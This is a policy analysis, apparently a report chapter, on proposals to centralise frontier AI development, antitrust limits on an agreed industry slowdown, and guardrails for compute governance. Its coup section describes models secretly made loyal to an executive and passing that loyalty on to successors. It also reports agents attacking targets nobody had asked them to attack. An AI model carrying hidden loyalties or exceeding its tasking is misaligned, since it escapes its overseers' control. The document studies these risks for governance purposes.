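Reporting duties, customer checks, licences and export controls work through chokepoints that already exist. A government that relies on them gives orders to Nvidia, Amazon or OpenAI but does not change how many such companies there are. Other proposals would deliberately concentrate frontier development, or the chips themselves, in fewer hands. The two approaches have very different effects on who holds power, but writers often conflate them because both depend on compute being easy to find and withhold.

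Suppose five laboratories can afford a training run above 10²⁷ operations, and three possible laws would use the same chokepoints to control such runs. The first requires each laboratory to pass a security check before a run, so all five can still train at that scale. The second bans these runs for everyone. The third bans them for everyone except one approved body, and it is the only one of the three that concentrates development, because the exemption creates a monopoly.

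### The main proposals

Most proposals to centralise AI development concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, which would do that work far better than people.

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, described an "island" for AI development in the Financial Times in April 2023, shortly before the British government chose him to lead its AI taskforce. Anyone building what he called "God-like AI" would have to work in one highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and a system could leave only after its makers had shown it was safe. Hogarth modelled the island on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly, but he only sketched the idea and did not include voting rules.

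Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, worked out a similar idea in more detail. Only the consortium would be allowed to train models above a cap, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ operations. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs, and would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to non-member countries. The consortium would first try to match existing models with designs it could prove safe, and would build stronger ones only if it succeeded. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) adopts the same plan and promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. That promise is hard to assess because the MAGIC paper doesn't say how members would vote or whether any would have a veto.

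In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. It wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private owners might well keep the hardware. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One obvious difference is that the atomic bomb had a single customer, whereas more than a billion people use AI.

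William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, prefers a different precedent: Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 and built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat balanced American control against allied influence. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent under the interim agreements. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent on top of the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support, at least for the first 60 days of a dispute.

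Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves, and investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. The project would pay one or more companies to develop the models. Half of its data centres would be in the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt it.

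A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give a model or whether to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The two-thirds rule may protect the allies less than it appears to. Only countries can vote, so if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the rule counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and the allies would depend on the six-founder requirement to block a major decision.

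The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, wants to gather AI chips in monitored facilities and stop frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's R1 model, which used about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

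At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. But it could reach 10²² in 18 days, so the coalition would have trouble enforcing its approval rule for medium-sized runs. Better algorithms would also weaken the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the coalition would have to cut the limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to restrict capabilities equally. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban much AI research, a step they call "normally a bad idea".

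| Proposal | Who could build frontier AI | Who would own or hold the compute | Who could block its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's island | People working in one secure facility | An intergovernmental body like CERN | Unspecified |
| MAGIC | The consortium | The consortium | Unspecified |
| American "Manhattan Project" | Government contractors or staff | Companies, the government or both | Mainly the president, and Congress through funding |
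| Intelsat for AGI | Companies that the project hires | The project, with half its data centres in the United States | For major decisions, the United States or any four founders; kill switches for all nine |
| MIRI's agreement | Nobody, until the coalition lifts the ban | Any owner, but in monitored facilities above 16 H100-equivalents | The coalition, which a US–China council would govern |

### What Washington has done in 2026

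The US government has not combined frontier AI development into one project. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, connects federal supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research, but leaves frontier models to companies.

Trump has shown more interest in the government owning part of those companies. In June he told reporters that government stakes would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He was still exploring the idea later that month (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*), and the stakes remained under discussion on 1 November (Kyrylenko, 2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*).

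If the government took a minority stake in each of five laboratories, they would remain separate but have a common shareholder that also regulates them. Like the government's share of Nvidia's sales to China, these stakes would give officials a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently.

In October Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate federal work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff. Days earlier Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to, in effect, police themselves. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that he had not said what powers the task force would have. The task force could come to lead a national project, but nothing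 announced so far gives it any chips or laboratories.

Nationalisation has supporters outside the administration. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues from the left that oligarchs should not control something he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) had already argued against government control in June, noting that every big change in information technology leads to calls for central management or public ownership. Ackerman shares the anti-monopoly writers' fear of private power, but nationalisation would change who owns the concentrated compute without creating a second supplier, and might concentrate it further.

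### The case for one project

Laboratories that fear losing to a competitor have a reason to cut short their safety tests. Merging them into one project would largely remove that reason, at least within the countries that joined. It would also leave fewer teams that might build a system they could not control.

A merged project would have much more compute than any of its members. At the end of 2025, the five leading Western developers together used 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling every year, so a merger would provide the same increase as about eleven months of growth at that rate. The project could spend those months on safety without falling behind. But the gain comes only once. Much of the compute also serves customers, and the project would have to cut them off to use all of it for research.

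One project would also be easier to guard. The MAGIC proposal describes a site with no internet connection, where researchers know only their own part of the work. It cites the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose secret although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, but does not mention that Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb. Isolation would also stop protecting the models once the project served the public, because it would have to copy them to data centres around the world, where thieves could try to steal them.

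With a single frontier project, inspectors would have only one place to visit and could stay there permanently. But they would be less independent if the project were national, because the government would be inspecting itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974, largely because critics thought its promotion had weakened its safety work.

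### Hadshar and Davidson's objections

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine these claims in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", though they stress how uncertain they are.

Some critics of a single frontier project agree that it would reduce racing between Western companies, but expect a smaller benefit than supporters do. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competition also has some benefits, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

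A merger of American laboratories could ease or worsen the race with China. Suppose the laboratories are three months ahead and a merger saves them four months of work. Their lead grows to seven months, which gives them time to pause. If China responds with a merger that also saves four months, the lead is still three months and both countries reach dangerous systems sooner. Hadshar and Davidson add that a large project would be more bureaucratic, and that China might try to slow it, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project would also be harder to pause if politicians had promoted it to the public as a way to beat China.

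China could not match a Western merger, at least on compute. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about a sixth as much compute as the five Western developers were using. Hadshar and Davidson list China's lack of compute among the reasons they might be wrong. Theft would matter more in that case, because a thief doesn't have to pay to train a stolen model.

They are also unsure whether a single project would be better protected against theft. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to do so, but it would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments would attack it harder and perhaps earlier. A very large project could even have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. They see no reason why the government could not secure several companies, or require them to secure themselves.

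Hadshar and Davidson's decisive objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best models widely or cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI, and few outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing. It would also be closer to the White House than any one of several companies could be. Its founders could require market access and oversight, but these would depend on policy, which is easier to abandon than the openness a company needs to keep up with competitors. Hadshar and Davidson say they have not seen a plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

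They also reject the argument that centralisation is inevitable and that people should therefore help design it. High costs push towards fewer projects, but not necessarily towards one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money.

Hadshar and Davidson assume in their comparison that the separate companies would be competently regulated, but Congress had passed none of its frontier AI bills by early December 2026. A single project looks better when the alternative is an unregulated race. Hadshar and Davidson also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. MIRI's researchers put it far higher, and would accept much more concentrated power to avoid such a catastrophe.

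### How one project could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, develops the point about power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AI that could replace those people would remove this check.

The report describes three ways this could help someone seize power. A leader could openly have AI systems built to obey him, for example by insisting that military robots follow the head of state. An AI company's chief executive could secretly make a model loyal to himself and have it pass that loyalty on to the models it helps build, until some of them run military equipment. Or a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

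A single project would make secret loyalties in AI models harder to find, because nobody outside it would understand the latest models well enough to audit them. If the project used its own AI for the audit, that AI might share the loyalty. If an army bought all its systems from the project, they would share any hidden flaw, and the army could not use other developers' systems to monitor them. With no competitors to keep up with, the project could also withhold its best models from everyone else.

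Having several projects also adds risk in this argument, because more people could attempt a coup. If the head of any project has a 2 per cent chance of attempting one, and the head of a sole project would succeed half the time, the risk with a single project is 1 per cent. With five projects, the total risk is lower only if each head's chance of success is below about 10 per cent. Competitors with similar AI might well reduce the chance of success that much, but nobody has measured the effect.

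The whole argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills a coup requires, and part of it also depends on armies handing over much of their force to machines. It identifies plausible mechanisms but doesn't show how likely they are. Forethought concedes that a single project could reduce racing and improve security, and advises governments to avoid centralising "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". If they do centralise, it prefers partnerships with companies to nationalisation, and wants several organisations to sell access to the project's models.

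Scher and colleagues respond to the worry about authoritarianism by arguing that a ban carries less risk of tyranny than the present course, which could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a fair reply to defenders of the status quo, but a weaker one to people who want several regulated companies. It also does not support MAGIC or a national project, since both would still build the technology.

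### Three arrangements compared

| | Several regulated companies | One national project | One international project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Continues unless regulation slows every company | Mostly ends at home; could speed up with China | Mostly ends among members; continues with China unless it joins |
| Security | Several targets, of uneven quality without common standards | One well-funded target that attracts stronger attacks | One target, but more governments with access |
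| Checks on power | Competitors, regulators and courts | One country's legislature and courts | Partner governments' votes and keys |
| Reversibility | Companies can merge later | Hard to split once it is far ahead | Members can agree to renegotiate, if the strongest keeps its word |

An international project has better checks than a national one, because abusing it would require several governments to conspire or be overpowered. MacAskill argues that each member would demand safeguards for fear that the others would shut it out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a fast enough jump in AI capabilities, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. But nine governments with one developer still have no second developer to check its models. Hiring two companies to audit each other would help, though it would lose some of the savings from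 merging.

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for reversing concentrated control. Its founders called their agreements interim and promised to renegotiate. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent, and in 2001 the members privatised the organisation. But an AGI project might give the United States a way to overpower its partners, which satellites did not. Control of nuclear material loosened more slowly. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of the material for atomic bombs and reactors, and it did not allow private ownership until 1964.

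Regulating separate companies is the easiest arrangement to undo. A government can merge laboratories later, but it would struggle to recreate competitors after their staff, chips and models had moved into one organisation. This favours starting with regulation while the evidence is so uncertain. But if a disaster were likely before regulation took effect, as MIRI believes, the ease of undoing regulation would be a poor reason to wait.

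### Whether oversight leads to centralisation

Someone can consistently support oversight through chokepoints and oppose a single project. Hadshar and Davidson take roughly this position. They oppose centralising on balance, but one option they want people to explore is having several projects that need a central body's approval before training much more capable models. Aarne and Petrie's international system would similarly keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres without merging the companies that own them.

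Critics may still fear that regulating existing chokepoints will lead to centralisation, and the centralisers' own plans partly support this fear. MAGIC would enforce its monopoly using cloud companies' customer records. Scher and colleagues propose stages that begin with transparency and end with the full ban. A government that had already registered every large cluster would find it easier to order the owners to move their chips. Licensing could also unintentionally reduce the number of laboratories if slow reviews drove out the smaller ones.

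The record so far does not show such a drift, since the Trump administration dropped both President Biden's reporting order and his worldwide caps on chip exports. American nuclear policy moved in the opposite direction, from a state monopoly to licensed private companies. A government also doesn't need a register to centralise, because five well-known companies own most of the world's AI compute. A register would matter more for finding smaller owners, and for an international ban like MIRI's, which has to cover nearly all of them.

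Lawmakers can make the drift toward a single project less likely. A licensing law could set conditions that any developer may meet, forbid officials from capping the number of licences, and leave chips and model parameters with their owners. It could also require a separate vote of the legislature before the government takes custody of either. A later legislature could repeal all this, particularly in the panic after an AI disaster or a Chinese breakthrough. Such a crisis seems more likely to lead to a single project than the gradual growth of reporting duties does, so even people who hope that nobody will build a merged project need to design the checks on it beforehand.

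## Deciding whether leading developers may agree to slow down

AI laboratories could race less without merging if they agreed to develop more slowly. In September 2026 the heads of several American developers publicly backed the idea. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are legally risky under American competition law, and within a week four customers had sued the companies.

The dispute began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents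 could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want developers to stop training models.

Anthropic immediately committed to one part of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging". *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks. Governments would have to permit the talks but would not have to join them.

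Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within a day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, posted "Dario is right". Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

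On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration has also called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect a business from competitors.

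Law360 describes a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one that would allow talks. The law treats talking about safety very differently from agreeing to slow down. However, Amodei's plan also included limits on progress, so his critics had some reason to read his request broadly.

### Why so few companies can agree

Epoch AI estimates that the four companies the customers sued were using about 5.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 84 per cent of the total used by the five leading Western developers. An agreement among four companies is easier to negotiate than one among fifty. It is also more likely to hold, like a ban on selling chips, because fewer companies have to comply.

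Economists expect a cartel to last when it has few members, they can detect and punish cheating, and newcomers find it hard to enter the market. A slowdown for safety needs the same conditions, and concentrated compute helps provide all of them. A large training run is hard to hide, a newcomer needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, and some developers depend on competitors for compute. For example, Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, so SpaceX could threaten to cut off part of Anthropic's compute.

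To verify that a competitor has slowed down, a company needs to know how many chips the competitor is training on. Members of a cartel exchange capacity figures for much the same reason. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the firm commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that competitors have an agreement.

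Even four willing companies might not be enough. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants no part in such a group, and Meta's AI laboratory accounted for the remaining 16 per cent of the five developers' compute. Chinese developers are outside it too. If the American companies stopped completely and Moonshot kept up its pace, it would close its 93-day gap in about three months, or in about six if they went at half speed. (Moonshot would probably slow down as well, since followers learn from leaders.)

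### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors, such as two bakeries sharing a delivery van, by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", or automatically, whatever the companies' reasons. An agreement between the bakeries to bake fewer loaves would normally fall into this second group.

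An agreement to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like an agreement among competitors to limit output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's decision in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), which said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits without weighing the evidence. The Court weighed the evidence in that case because college sports teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA. AI developers would find it harder to persuade a court to weigh the evidence, since they can make their products without agreeing on anything.

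A court that did weigh the evidence might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a collapsing building can also kill people who had no part in the contract, so the developers' case would have to rest mainly on the scale of the danger.

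Each company may legally slow down alone. A 1961 Supreme Court decision about railways that campaigned against truckers also lets competitors lobby together for a law that would slow them all. If such a law passes, companies that obey it are not conspiring. Informal approval from officials protects companies much less. In 1940, oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to keep prices high, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. A voluntary accord with the White House would therefore not make an agreement between companies to slow down lawful.

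Even a public offer to coordinate with competitors can be legally risky. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, of using a conference call with investors to invite its only rival to collude. In 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This offer is similar in form to Valassis's, though its motive is very different.

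### Buist v. Anthropic

Four AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September in the federal court for northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven loss).

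The complaint contains no internal documents. It alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treats Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Stan reports that it also uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. It does not claim that their fears about safety are fake.

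The weakest part of the case is the agreement itself. "Pace the frontier" has no number, date or penalty attached, and endorsing an opinion does not commit a chief executive to delaying a product. The promise to admit evaluators doesn't restrict output at all. Lehane's remark could be more useful to the plaintiffs. It would make their case much stronger if the companies had exchanged training schedules, but it proves little if they exchanged safety tests. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they received worse products than they would have without an agreement, which is hard because nobody knows what the companies would have released. No court seems to have ruled on any of this by early December.

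Even a weak case could be expensive if it succeeded. If 20 million subscribers joined a claim and a jury found that the slowdown had cost each of them $12, the companies would owe $240 million in actual losses, or $720 million after trebling. Felstead argues that such risks deter useful cooperation, even cooperation that would survive in court. He cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only those already released, possibly for fear of regulators. Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption suggests that the deterrent is weaker than Felstead feared, at least for a company that believes the danger is close.

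### The anti-monopoly answer

In the Washington Monthly, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they do not want competitors to stop talking about safety. Their *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) offers a structure for such talks until the federal government provides real leadership. They therefore object to companies escaping the law or permanently setting the pace, not to cooperation itself.

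Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that collusion would weaken legal liability. The threat of lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She wants stronger rights for private citizens to sue, more protection for whistleblowers, and enforcement by both state and federal governments, so that capturing one regulator does not give an industry control over all of them.

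Teachout is right about most information-sharing. Her claim about liability is also plausible. A company sued for negligence often defends itself by pointing to what the rest of its industry does, so competitors who agree on a low standard give one another a defence. She is less convincing when she says that investors will not fund products with catastrophic risks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market while Amodei was warning of disaster.

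Karpf asks why the company that is winning the race should help decide its speed. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slowdown agreed while Anthropic leads would tend to preserve that lead. Ferguson, a Republican appointee, reached much the same conclusion as the anti-monopoly writers. But neither he nor Teachout explains how a company could safely slow down alone, which was the problem the exemption was supposed to solve. Anthropic's institute had admitted in the spring or early summer that a company that paused alone would mostly change who was in front.

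### Felstead's proposals

Felstead agrees with Hanley and Rao that AI developers should not get a general exemption, but unlike them, he wants Congress to protect some agreements to pause. His first long treatment, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), describes several kinds of cooperation, including shared incident reports, joint tests, common standards and pooled compute for safety work. Pooled compute could help smaller laboratories, which cannot spare many chips for testing.

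Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes four changes to the law or to the way officials apply it:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research a rule-of-reason hearing and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act now excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would admit those that demonstrably reduce a risk, if they were temporary and open to review.
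- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which says whether it would challenge a particular plan.

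Some of this has begun. The two agencies have opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. Ferguson is suspicious of exemptions but had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to exempt the sharing of threat information from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which is still pending.

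Antitrust specialists mostly prefer guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel from across the political spectrum in November, and almost nobody wanted Congress to write an exemption. One member warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standards organisation could serve the same purpose under existing law. The panel's reluctance to excuse business is more striking because the Chamber is a business lobby, although it published only a selection of anonymous answers.

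Federal officials can issue guidance on what they intend to do, but it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who could still sue over an agreement to slow down. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped the Buist case. An American waiver would not bind the European Union either. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and, as Constantin notes, has since written a safe harbour for competitors' standards only where they concern sustainability.

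### Which cooperation needs an exemption

| Cooperation | Risk under present American law | Most suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and threats | Low, if companies leave out prices and release plans | Guidance, or a narrow exemption like the one for cyber threats |
| Testing one another's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Business review letter |
| Setting safety standards | Moderate, because a standard can shut out newcomers | Open standards body, with guidance |
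| Pooling compute for safety research | Moderate | Existing law on joint research |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Very low, since each company can do it alone | Voluntary now, compulsory later |
| Agreeing to pause or limit progress | High | Government order |

Most useful cooperation therefore needs no exemption. An agreed slowdown is the hard case, and a cleverer contract does not solve it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause, and other developers should pause work on similar models. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when a pause begins. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

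Only Congress can fully protect a slowdown from lawsuits in American courts, either by exempting a private agreement or by ordering the companies to slow down. An exemption is a smaller step for Congress, and engineers who know the models could change the terms faster than officials could. But it would leave Meta free to refuse and then take the others' customers, and it would let the leading companies choose limits that suit them. An order could cover every developer above a compute threshold, with published terms that a newcomer could challenge in court. The anti-monopoly writers have the better argument, provided they support the order as well as oppose the exemption.

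Amodei has moved in the same direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from liability. Those two positions meet some of Teachout's objections. Amodei also supports the three chip measures proposed for the defence bill, which would help American developers slow down without losing their lead over China. Of the bills already before Congress, the SAFE AI draft is closest to his proposal, since it would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

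The form of the limit would affect competition as much as the choice of who sets it. Suppose the leading developer's largest training run uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations and a newcomer's uses 10²⁶. If the order lets every developer double its largest run each year, the newcomer will never exceed a quarter of the leader's size. If the order instead sets a single ceiling of 4 × 10²⁶ for all developers, the leader has to wait and the newcomer can catch up. Leading companies have a reason to prefer the first rule, and anti-monopoly writers should want the second, although it would eventually give inspectors more frontier laboratories to monitor. Neither rule would limit improvements in algorithms, so an order meant to address Amodei's main worry would also have to restrict how much of their research developers hand over to AI.

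## Limiting those who control the compute

A government that can order AI developers to slow down can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Anti-monopoly writers fear that compute governance would add to power that is already too concentrated. Safety researchers mainly respond by proposing limits on the overseers. The order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows what happens without such limits, although it concerned access to models rather than chips.

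The directive, issued on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, according to *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026), which traces the order to a trick that made the models search code for security flaws. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that rival models such as GPT-5.5 shared it. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. The directive gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce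 Department had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, still without explaining them.

### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance. The first is to exclude consumer hardware and chips not meant for AI. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a law could exempt nearly all computing. It would have to define the covered hardware by type and cluster size, and ideally only the legislature could widen the definition.

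Even a careful definition of which chips to regulate may come under pressure to expand. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US–China agreement on AI, mainly regulates AI chips. But if production of phones and laptops looked likely to double, the AI Futures Project would consider capping production or redesigning the devices' chips so that nobody could train AI on them. It estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten.

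To protect privacy, regulators should learn no more than they need, perhaps only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent in "information barriers", which let inspectors confirm enough about a warhead to check an agreement without learning its design. Until chips can do something similar for AI models, a statute could specify which records officials may demand, who may see them and when officials must delete them.

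Sastry and colleagues would allow advance controls, such as bans and licences, only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. A law could require officials, before they restrict anyone, to find in writing that the potential harm is that large and that the restriction would reduce the danger. The second finding would have been hard to make in June, because removing only Anthropic's models did little to protect software if GPT-5.5 could do the same searches.

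They also want regulators to review their rules at least once a year, because a threshold can become too strict as well as too loose. They model this on an American programme for dangerous germs and toxins, whose governing law requires officials to review the list of those substances at least every two years. An expiry date is stronger than a duty to review, since officials can review a bad rule and keep it. But a good rule could expire because Congress was too busy or divided to renew it. A sensible compromise would let reporting duties continue by default, while powers to stop someone's work would lapse unless the legislature renewed them.

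The last guardrail is a set of legal safeguards, preferably in statute. They include public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator, public reports, and review by judges. American export law lacks two of these. With narrow exceptions, Justia's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* (2024) exempts officials from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public consultation and allow ordinary challenges in court. Officials often ask for comments anyway. A company can still argue that they violated the Constitution, but it cannot get the usual review of whether a decision was reasonable.

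Export decisions sometimes need speed and secrecy, which is a fair reason for some exemption from ordinary review. That reason is weaker when an order shuts down an American company's product at home. Congress could restore ordinary review for such orders and let judges read secret evidence in private.

### Three signatures out of five

Dividing a power among several bodies limits it even if one of them behaves badly. Suppose a government may suspend a developer's large training runs only if three of five bodies sign the order: the safety regulator, the competition authority, a committee of the legislature, a panel of judges and an independent auditor. As with chip licences that need signatures from three of five governments, any three bodies acting together can abuse the power or block its use.

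Assume, with invented numbers, that each body has a 5 per cent chance of signing an abusive order and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a necessary one, and that they decide independently. There are ten ways to choose three bodies out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five. The chance that an abusive order gets at least three signatures is therefore

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent

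The same method gives the other figures:

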